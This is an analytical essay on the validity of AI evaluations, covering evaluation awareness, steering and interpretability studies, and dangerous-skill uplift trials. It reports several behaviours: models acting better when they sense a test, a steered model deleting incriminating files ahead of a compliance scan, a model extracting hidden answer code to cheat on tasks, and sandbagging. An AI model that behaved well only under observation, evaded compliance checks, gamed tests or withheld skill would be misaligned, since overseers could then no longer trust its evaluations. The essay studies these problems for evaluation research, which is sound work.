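Anthropic's researchers tried this before they released Sonnet 4.5. Their main test had 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that each gave the model a chance to misbehave in its own interest. In one, the model has been passing a company's techniques to students. It reads emails showing that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

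Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. Sonnet 4.5 might have been better behaved than Sonnet 4, or just better at recognizing tests.

The researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that they suspected of supporting evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on. The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model against one direction at a time and reran the scenarios. They did the same with two other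 tests, one about sabotaging research and one about financial crimes.

| Test | Responses stating awareness, before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Highest rate after steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but suppressing only some of them increased misbehaviour, mostly to between 1% and 5%. In the scenario with the compliance scan, the model normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasted being tested with having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unstated awareness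 had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model didn't discuss the deletion, which was unusual, and the steering may have just damaged its reasoning.

Damaged reasoning is a less likely explanation for another case. In a separate set of longer tests, another AI model set up situations to try to draw out bad behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data but noted that this broke the policy, so it still knew the rule.

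### What the controls excluded

Steering hard enough in any direction might make a model misbehave. To test this, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen sparse features at the same strength as the awareness features. Stated awareness fell less than with the awareness features, and the model never misbehaved on the honeypots. This is good evidence that the direction matters for the sparse features, but weaker evidence for the directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same size.

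A randomly chosen feature probably has little to do with shutdowns or incriminating files, so a stricter control would suppress features that are relevant to the scenario but distinct from awareness, such as caution or wrongdoing. The "fake or suspicious content" feature might represent suspicion in general, and a less suspicious model might be less careful whether or not it was in a test. This comparison follows from Campbell and Fiske's requirement that a measure differ from measures of similar properties.

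Anthropic's researchers also consider whether some of the directions combine awareness with ethical behaviour. They think this is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour, but they say they can't definitively rule it out.

They also studied 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, because too many of the final version's responses mentioned a test. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Suppressing a feature can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the feature explains little of the ordinary variation in that behaviour.

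The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that part of the improvement during training came from awareness and part was independent of it. That seems reasonable, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement was real. If 8 of 100 scenarios produce misbehaviour, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's rate. The highest of 14 results is also likely to be high partly by chance.

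### A model whose ordinary behaviour is known

Nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would do if the honeypot scenarios were real, so we can't tell whether 8% is closer to the truth than 0%. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model for which they did know the answer.

The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, writing type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) in the programming language Python. They first trained the model on documents that described it as using type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use, and as knowing that a particular cue always meant a test. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote more type hints in tests than in ordinary use, so a successful correction had to make it write fewer during a test.

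Steering did this even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues had built the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't have been a by-product of teaching the model about type hints. This experiment is the best evidence that steering can recover the behaviour a model shows outside a test, because the researchers could compare the result with a known answer.

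Type hints make for a clean experiment because they have nothing to do with ethics, but safety tests measure ethically relevant behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used the same 16 pairs of prompts to build a steering direction for QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that can use tools. Steering away from awareness lowered the refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%. Stated awareness fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.073).

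Steering might have reduced refusals by reducing the model's unstated awareness of being tested. Or the steering direction might have overlapped with whatever makes the model refuse, in which case steering would also reduce refusals in ordinary use. Experiments on the type-hint model can't show which explanation is right, because it had no refusals for steering to reduce. It also learned about a single reliable cue from documents written for that purpose, whereas a commercial model might recognise tests from many weak clues. A closer test of the method would use a model trained to refuse harmful requests in tests and accept a known share of them elsewhere.

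### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to measure evaluation awareness without changing the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder compresses a model's activations into ordinary sentences, then rebuilds the activations from those sentences.

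It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first network when the second reconstructs the activations closely, so descriptions that earn a high reward should contain information from the activations. The trained systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

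This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that unprepared copies wrote nonsense, so they first trained both networks on summaries they got by asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This made the descriptions readable, but it may also have introduced some of Opus 4.5's guesses about how models think.

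The descriptions led to at least one finding that the researchers could confirm in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

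### Three tests of the awareness readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured awareness in Opus 4.6 by choosing 50 random tokens from each transcript and obtaining a description for each one. An automated grader decided whether each description showed awareness of a test, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This shows that the grader classifies descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions are right about the model.

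The researchers then changed conditions that ought to affect whether the model thinks it is in a test, and checked whether the readings changed too:

- They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of ordinary use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, counted as aware.
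- They steered the model towards or away from awareness on six evaluations. The readings moved in the expected direction on all six.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The comparison with ordinary use is a known-groups test, and the other two extend the same idea to conditions that the researchers changed themselves.

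### Do the readings detect a belief?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's true belief is unobservable but conclude that their method can detect unstated awareness. These claims are consistent, since psychologists infer anxiety in much the same way, without observing it directly. The conclusion is well supported if the readings would probably have been different had they tracked something other than belief.

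The descriptions might only reflect that a text resembles a test, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. That would also explain the results of the comparison with ordinary use and of the rewritten prompts, because benchmark questions look like test questions and realistic rewrites look less like them. The two Claude Code transcripts fit this explanation better, because both were conversations about designing evaluations in which nobody was testing the model.

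The steering result adds less evidence than it seems to. The researchers built the steering direction from a prompt saying that the model was being tested. They added this direction at every layer, then read activations that contained it. The descriptions would probably have mentioned testing more often even if the model's belief had not changed.

Researchers could check whether the readings reflect the model's belief that it is being tested or only the topic of evaluations. They could compare many ordinary conversations about evaluations with tests that avoid the usual wording but give the model some other reason for suspicion. Higher readings in the tests than in the conversations would be much better evidence of a belief.

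The descriptions also contain false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. For a passage about Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details. Most of the false statements were still related to the subject.

A remark that the model is in a test is more like a theme than a detail, which is some reason to trust it. But if false statements tend to stay close to the text's subject, a contrived story about blackmail and shutdown is the sort of text that might produce a false remark about safety testing. The network that writes the descriptions began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and might recognise the story as a test even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this network could make inferences of its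 own, but think this less likely because it sees only one token's activations, not the whole text. They measured errors only in statements about the text, because they had no way to check statements about the model's thinking.

The rule for counting transcripts makes false statements more of a problem. The researchers recommend trusting claims that recur across several tokens, but they count a transcript as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware. Only 4% of Claude Code transcripts did, so errors must be much rarer there. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 13%, and it may be different for contrived scenarios that a model takes to be real.

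The method also misses awareness. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. This is partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even descriptions of the tokens next to the model's statement didn't mention a test. These cases are close to a positive control, since the model had just written down its suspicion. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware.

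Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare evaluations, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Their evidence supports such comparisons fairly well. But none of these three experiments tested whether the measured awareness made the model behave better.

### Neurons for awareness and refusal

Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons involved when a model says it is in a test. They collected QwQ-32B's written reasoning on AgentHarm and had another model mark each sentence that mentioned a test. They then ranked QwQ-32B's 1.8 million neurons by how much their behavior differed between those sentences and the rest of the same reasoning. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences explicitly mentioned refusing, so the method wasn't simply picking out refusals.

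The researchers suppressed the top-ranked neurons by holding each one at its average value from the unmarked text while the model read the prompt and wrote its answer. Without suppression, QwQ-32B and three versions of another open model stated awareness of being evaluated in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses. Suppressing 5,000 neurons cut this to at most 1.4%, while suppressing 5,000 randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

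Refusals fell too. If they fell only because the model stopped writing that it was in a test, the refusal rate should not have changed on questions where it never wrote this. Feng and colleagues checked this on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, using about 400 questions in each of three runs. They kept only questions on which QwQ-32B didn't mention a test before or after suppression. With 30,000 neurons suppressed, the refusal rate on these questions fell from 0.565 to 0.464. With 30,000 random neurons suppressed instead, the rate was 0.545.

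Something other than the missing statements must therefore have lowered the refusal rate. The cause could have been weaker unstated awareness, or the neurons might also contribute directly to refusing. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. Feng and colleagues calculated such a direction for each layer by comparing prompts that QwQ-32B usually refused with prompts it usually answered. Neurons whose output strongly affected this direction were four to six times as common among the awareness neurons as among random ones.

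### Dividing the fall in refusals

To estimate how much each explanation contributes, Feng and colleagues ran all 440 SORRY-Bench questions three times under three conditions. The steps with 10,000 neurons were as follows.

1. They left the model alone, and it refused 59.7% of the requests.
2. They suppressed the awareness neurons, and the refusal rate fell to 54.0%.
3. They suppressed the same neurons but cancelled the part of the change that lay along each layer's refusal direction. The refusal rate was 57.3%.

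Suppression lowered the refusal rate by 5.7 percentage points, and restoring the refusal component recovered 3.3 of those points, or 57%. The other 2.4 points can't have come from that component. Feng and colleagues divided them by whether the model's original response mentioned a test. Responses that mentioned one contributed 4% of the total fall in refusals, and the others contributed 39%. The table gives results for three neuron counts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

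| Neurons suppressed | Fall in refusals | Responses that had stated awareness | Shared refusal component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

Stated awareness explains only 4% to 10% of the fall, partly because QwQ-32B stated it in only 108 of 1,320 responses on this benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of its honeypot responses, so stated awareness could explain a much larger share there.

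The remaining 39% to 47% is only an upper bound on the effect of unstated awareness, because it includes every other effect of suppressing thousands of neurons. Feng and colleagues also used a probe for unstated awareness. Its reading on the prompts fell by 1.98 when they suppressed 30,000 awareness neurons, but it also fell by 1.07 when they suppressed random neurons, so more than half of the 1.98 drop may have had nothing to do with awareness.

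The shared refusal component, at 48% to 57%, is the hardest part to interpret because the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons push the model towards refusing whenever it sees a harmful request, or only when it recognises a test. In the first case, suppressing them removes some of the model's ordinary caution, so an evaluator would underestimate how often it refuses real users. In the second, the neurons are how awareness affects the score, and a correction ought to remove their effect. Researchers could check whether the same neurons are active on harmful requests from real conversations that don't resemble a test.

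These results make the bundling that worried Anthropic more plausible, although they come from a different model and method. Anthropic doubted the bundling mainly because the prompts and features didn't mention good or bad behaviour. But the awareness neurons in QwQ-32B were identified using sentences that almost never mentioned refusing, and they still affected refusals.

### Is evaluation awareness one construct?

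Researchers have measured evaluation awareness by reading activations, counting how often a model mentions a test, and watching whether its behaviour changes. If these methods all measure the same construct, their results should agree at least roughly.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across as many as 37 open models. One was how well a model could tell transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations when asked, and another was how well a probe could make a similar distinction from the model's activations. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant. Models that were better at recognising evaluations changed their responses to harmful requests less when the researchers changed how they described the situation, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation between a model's ability to recognise evaluations and the probe's accuracy was only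 −0.11.

Some of the measures depend on format. Gemma2-9B-Instruct distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.676, but this fell to 0.508, about the same as guessing, on prompts in which benchmark formatting no longer indicated an evaluation. In another experiment, the same model answered questions about whether a text came from testing or ordinary use, and its accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8% when the questions were reworded. A probe on its activations still separated the reworded questions almost perfectly, so the model had information that it didn't use in its answers.

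Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' activations with their statements, prompt by prompt. They built probes for six open models from the prompt pairs Hua and colleagues had used. At its best layer, every probe separated ordinary conversations from evaluation prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. They then gave the models 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and had another model score, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of being evaluated. The rank correlation between these scores and the probe readings did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer. For four of the six models, the probe did no better than random directions.

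By contrast, when Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction, the average awareness score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. This shows that the direction can affect what a model says about tests, but not that the model normally uses it. Steering with a direction built from phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" might simply make models more likely to mention evaluators.

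Weak correlations don't prove that the measures track different properties. In the MASK experiment, at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, so the probe had very little variation to predict. Unreliable measures also correlate weakly even when they track the same property. If two such measures each had a reliability of 0.3, their expected correlation would be only about 0.3, which could easily not be statistically significant with 35 models. Nayan and colleagues would need to repeat each measurement on the same models to find out how much of the disagreement is noise.

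The measures could also disagree somewhat even if evaluation awareness is a single construct. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or recognise it and behave as usual. The studies do show that an evaluator can't use one measure in place of another. A report that a model rarely mentions tests doesn't show that it rarely recognises them, and a probe that detects evaluation prompts doesn't show whether the model behaves differently because of them.

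Evaluation awareness can make some models behave more safely and others less safely. Suppressing it made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more and QwQ-32B refuse less. But when Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards evaluation, the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded rose by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it by about as much. Steering in random directions had no such effect. An evaluator who assumed that awareness always makes a model look safer would have corrected Llama's score in the wrong direction.

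### Which score should a developer report?

Suppose a developer wants to correct QwQ-32B's original refusal rate of 59.7% on SORRY-Bench, using the results for 10,000 neurons. If she subtracts only the part of the fall in refusals that came from responses mentioning a test, the corrected rate is about 59.5%. If she also subtracts the remainder, assuming it reflects unstated awareness, she gets 57.3%. If she also attributes the shared refusal component to awareness, she gets 54.0%.

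To choose between these figures, she would need to know how often the model refuses similar requests from real users. Hua and colleagues could make such a comparison because they had trained the behaviour themselves. A company could attempt it by finding requests in its usage records that match the test questions, then checking which corrected refusal rate comes closest to the real one. If one method of suppressing awareness predicted ordinary behaviour well across several models and kinds of request, she would have some reason to trust it on the next model. Until then, she can report the steered results beside the original score to show how much that score might depend on awareness, but not as an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

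She can also use internal measures to choose a better test. Anthropic's researchers concluded from their work on Sonnet 4.5 that they needed more realistic evaluations, and readings from a natural language autoencoder could help identify them. If a rewritten scenario produces fewer signs of awareness and the model still behaves well without any steering, awareness becomes a less likely explanation for the original score. This requires only that the readings rank scenarios correctly, which is all Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim for them. She would still have to check that the rewrite tempts the model as much as the original did, since a more realistic scenario might also make misbehaving less appealing.

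## Can model internals confirm that a test measures a dangerous skill?

A company can check a refusal test by comparing how often its model refuses on the test with how often it refuses real users. It can do this without knowing what evaluation awareness is or which neurons represent it. Evaluators can also check some tests of dangerous skills against something they can observe, so they need internal evidence less often for these tests than for tests of honesty.

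### Claims about outcomes and claims about constructs

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish two kinds of claim based on test scores. One is about a criterion, which someone can measure directly, such as the share of questions in a linear algebra textbook that a model answers correctly. The other is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer who claims that it will also do well on the textbook can test it on the textbook questions. If she claims that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, she must say what such reasoning includes and give evidence that the olympiad problems test it.

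Salaudeen and colleagues ask for more evidence the further a claim goes beyond the measurement. If a claim is about the same thing the test measured, the items have to cover the subject and the result has to hold outside the test. If it is about a different outcome, the score also has to predict that outcome. Claims about constructs, such as reasoning, need still more, including the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl described. Following the education researchers Lissitz and Samuelsen, Salaudeen and colleagues accept that olympiad scores could validly predict textbook scores even if nobody can say whether the olympiad tests reasoning or pattern recognition.

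Many claims about a model's skill at cyberattack are about outcomes. Suppose an evaluator copies a company's network, including its outdated software, and gives a model a day to break in. If the model succeeds, it can break into that network, and no finding about its activations could make this more certain. To learn whether it would also break into other networks, or into one where staff are watching for intruders, she would have to test it under those conditions. An internal check might show whether the model worked out the attack or recalled a published account of it, but she could learn this more directly by planting a weakness that nobody has written about.

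Nobody can ethically build a biological weapon to see whether a test predicted success, so evaluators have to use stand-ins, such as laboratory exercises that resemble part of the work or written plans that experts score. They must also argue that success on the stand-in would carry over to the real task.

### Knowledge, ability and help

People use "dangerous skill" for at least three properties. A model might know something, such as how to keep cells alive in a dish. It might be able to complete a task, such as designing an experiment that works. Or it might help a person do something she couldn't otherwise do, which researchers call uplift. A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, it could pass an exam on cell culture and design a good experiment, while the beginner it advises still contaminates every dish.

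Internal checks are most clearly useful for testing what a model knows. If a probe can read the right answer from a model's activations while the model writes a wrong one, the model probably holds information that its score doesn't reflect. The main evidence that a model can complete a task is that it succeeds, although understanding the mechanism it uses could help an evaluator predict which other tasks it can manage.

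Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what she would have achieved without it. An evaluator who gives the same model to a virologist and a philosophy student will probably measure different amounts of uplift, and the amounts will change again if the alternative to the model is a good library or a search engine. The model's weights are the same in every case, so they cannot determine the uplift by themselves. Its activations depend on what the user types, so they might show that she asked a poor question. But they do not record what she would have done without the model, or whether she kept her equipment sterile.

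*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that access to AI may improve, reduce or not change people's performance, depending on the task, the people, the system and the context. It recommends describing a trial by the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative the system is compared with. An internal check examines only the AI system.

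A model can give good instructions without providing uplift, as a study at Amazon shows. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little relevant training to plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools, some used a model from the start, and some made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans made with the model sometimes rated as highly as instructions from an expert, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain.

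An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have missed this, because she also needs to know what people could do without the model. The results still depend on expert judgement, since experts estimated each plan's chance of success and nobody carried the plans out. Gupta and colleagues also separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one, so the same group of people can have a different amount of uplift for each.

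### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

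The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They later calculated that, at the rate they observed without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By Mayo's standard, the claim that the models gave no help has not passed a severe test. The result is stronger evidence against the very large benefit that Hong and colleagues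 planned for.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that people with AI models would succeed at a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times the rate of people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the assumptions of that analysis, the probability that the AI models helped at all was about 85%. People with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These findings suggest modest help, but they are weaker evidence than a result on the outcome chosen in advance.

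### What the trial says about written biology tests

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, novices could use o3 and other models that performed well on such tests, yet most failed the core laboratory tasks. A high score on a written biology test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will enable a novice to do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overestimate models' effect on such work.

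The trial did not show that the written tests fail to measure knowledge, or that their scores are useless for predicting uplift. To find out whether scores predict uplift, researchers would have to compare how much low-scoring and high-scoring models help people. In this trial, people could switch freely among models from three companies, so the results compare the models only as a group with the internet and can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more.

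A trial that compared models separately would be expensive. If 6.6% of people finish without a model and a good model doubles that, the standard formula gives roughly 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing five models against a control group would take more than 1,900 people. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers puts its cost at $1.9 million and proposes running such trials about twice a year. Companies could use the results to check the quicker written tests they can repeat on every new model.

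The uplift was much larger on tasks that people complete at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. However, only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice tasks, and another 47 worked on the coding tasks.

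Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so an evaluator who tested only the models would have overestimated what these people could achieve. Testing only the people would have underestimated the models. The researcher writing for METR makes the same point about the laboratory trial, whose results depended on both what the models could do and how well people used them. More practised users might get more help from the same models.

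### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Laboratory work requires practical skill that people may not be able to learn from text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes skill rather than knowledge as usually the main barrier for untrained people. The laboratory trial seemed to fit this view. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. Of the people with models, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task.

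In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues later examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the wrong method. Only 29 people had a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). People who choose correctly may also be better at practical work, so the others might not have succeeded at the same rate even with the right advice.

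The models often gave wrong advice on this step, which requires no laboratory work. Evaluators could have found that failure by giving the models the same problem, without recruiting any novices. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written prompts than 2026 models are, and made several mistakes that the newer models avoid. They expect a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Nobody appears to have published such a laboratory trial yet.

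Internal checks could help explain failures of this kind. If a model's activations contained the right choice when a vague prompt led it to answer wrongly, better prompts might be enough to make it more helpful. If the activations didn't contain the right choice, the model might need more training or different tools. Evaluators could use these checks to predict which models will give people more help, but they would still need another trial to test the prediction.

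Researchers are also changing the written tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research institute, found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many existing tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Such tests may cover laboratory work better, but that would not show that they predict uplift.

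Even if researchers could reliably measure uplift in the laboratory, they would still need to estimate how much danger it creates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. That likelihood depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak and what else stops them, which researchers can't learn from a model's weights.

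### Deciding what counts as success

Sometimes evaluators know what a model did and still disagree about its score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

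| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. A perfect internal check that showed what the model was doing in each attempt, and whether it knew it was breaking the rules, would let METR identify every case of cheating. METR would still have to decide how to score those cases.

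How to score the cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants a model to write software should count it as failure, because the company's own projects won't come with hidden answers. Someone who wants to know whether a model could get around a computer system's restrictions has reason to count an exploit as success. Even then, 270 hours would be a poor measure of that skill, because a task that would take a person weeks to complete honestly might contain a loophole she could find in ten minutes.

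Part of the disagreement is factual, however. METR could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks to see whether the model can solve them without cheating. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which helps explain why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

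Refusals raise a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they measured how well models did alone on one long virology test. This is reasonable for estimating how much help a user would get from those versions of the models, but less suitable for estimating the models' knowledge, because a model that refuses may be able to answer correctly.

### Missing skill and withheld skill

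An evaluator can see when a model refuses, but might not notice sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can while appearing to try. Underestimating a dangerous skill matters a great deal, because a company might release a model on the strength of its low score. A model with a low score might lack the skill, withhold it, or have it but need better prompts or tools. The last possibility is easy to overlook. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the models to examine, although pictures of an experiment might have helped the models find mistakes.

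The evidence that internal checks can distinguish a skill the model lacks from one it is withholding is mixed. "Telling FIBS" tested probes on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probes had trouble detecting the model's false denials until the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is withholding a skill usually has no such example to show it. Even if the probes worked perfectly, she would learn only that the denial was false, and would still have to find out how good the model is at mathematics.

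She could instead look for information the model had but didn't use. In Jayabahu's game, a probe could still recover the secret from a model that lied about it. But the secret was a single number, and the probe was trained on labelled lies. A skill such as breaking into a network involves many decisions over several hours, and the right one often depends on what happened earlier, so there is no single answer for a probe to find. Finding unused information also wouldn't show that the model withheld it deliberately, because a confusing prompt could also keep the model from using it.

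Researchers can create known cases of withheld skill more easily than known cases of honesty, because they can measure a skill before they train a model to hide it. They could train a model to hide a harmless skill, such as chess, and compare it with a model that never learned to play. If both models lost equally often, a colleague who didn't know which was which could try to identify the one hiding its skill from their activations. A model trained to forget chess would make a poor comparison, since it might only have learned to hide what it knew.

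A check that passed this test might still miss concealment that arose in another way. A negative result would have the same limits as a negative result for memorization, and it also would not rule out that the evaluator had used poor prompts or tools.

A model's behaviour can show that it has a skill, but no number of failures can show that it lacks one. If a model fails a task a hundred times and then succeeds without cheating, and the task is too complex to complete by luck, it has the skill, whatever caused the failures. If a model solves 12% of the tasks in a dangerous-skill test, the evaluator can report that it can solve at least that many under those conditions, and describe what she did to bring out its best performance. To treat 12% as the limit of what the model can do, she would need much better evidence that it wasn't holding back.
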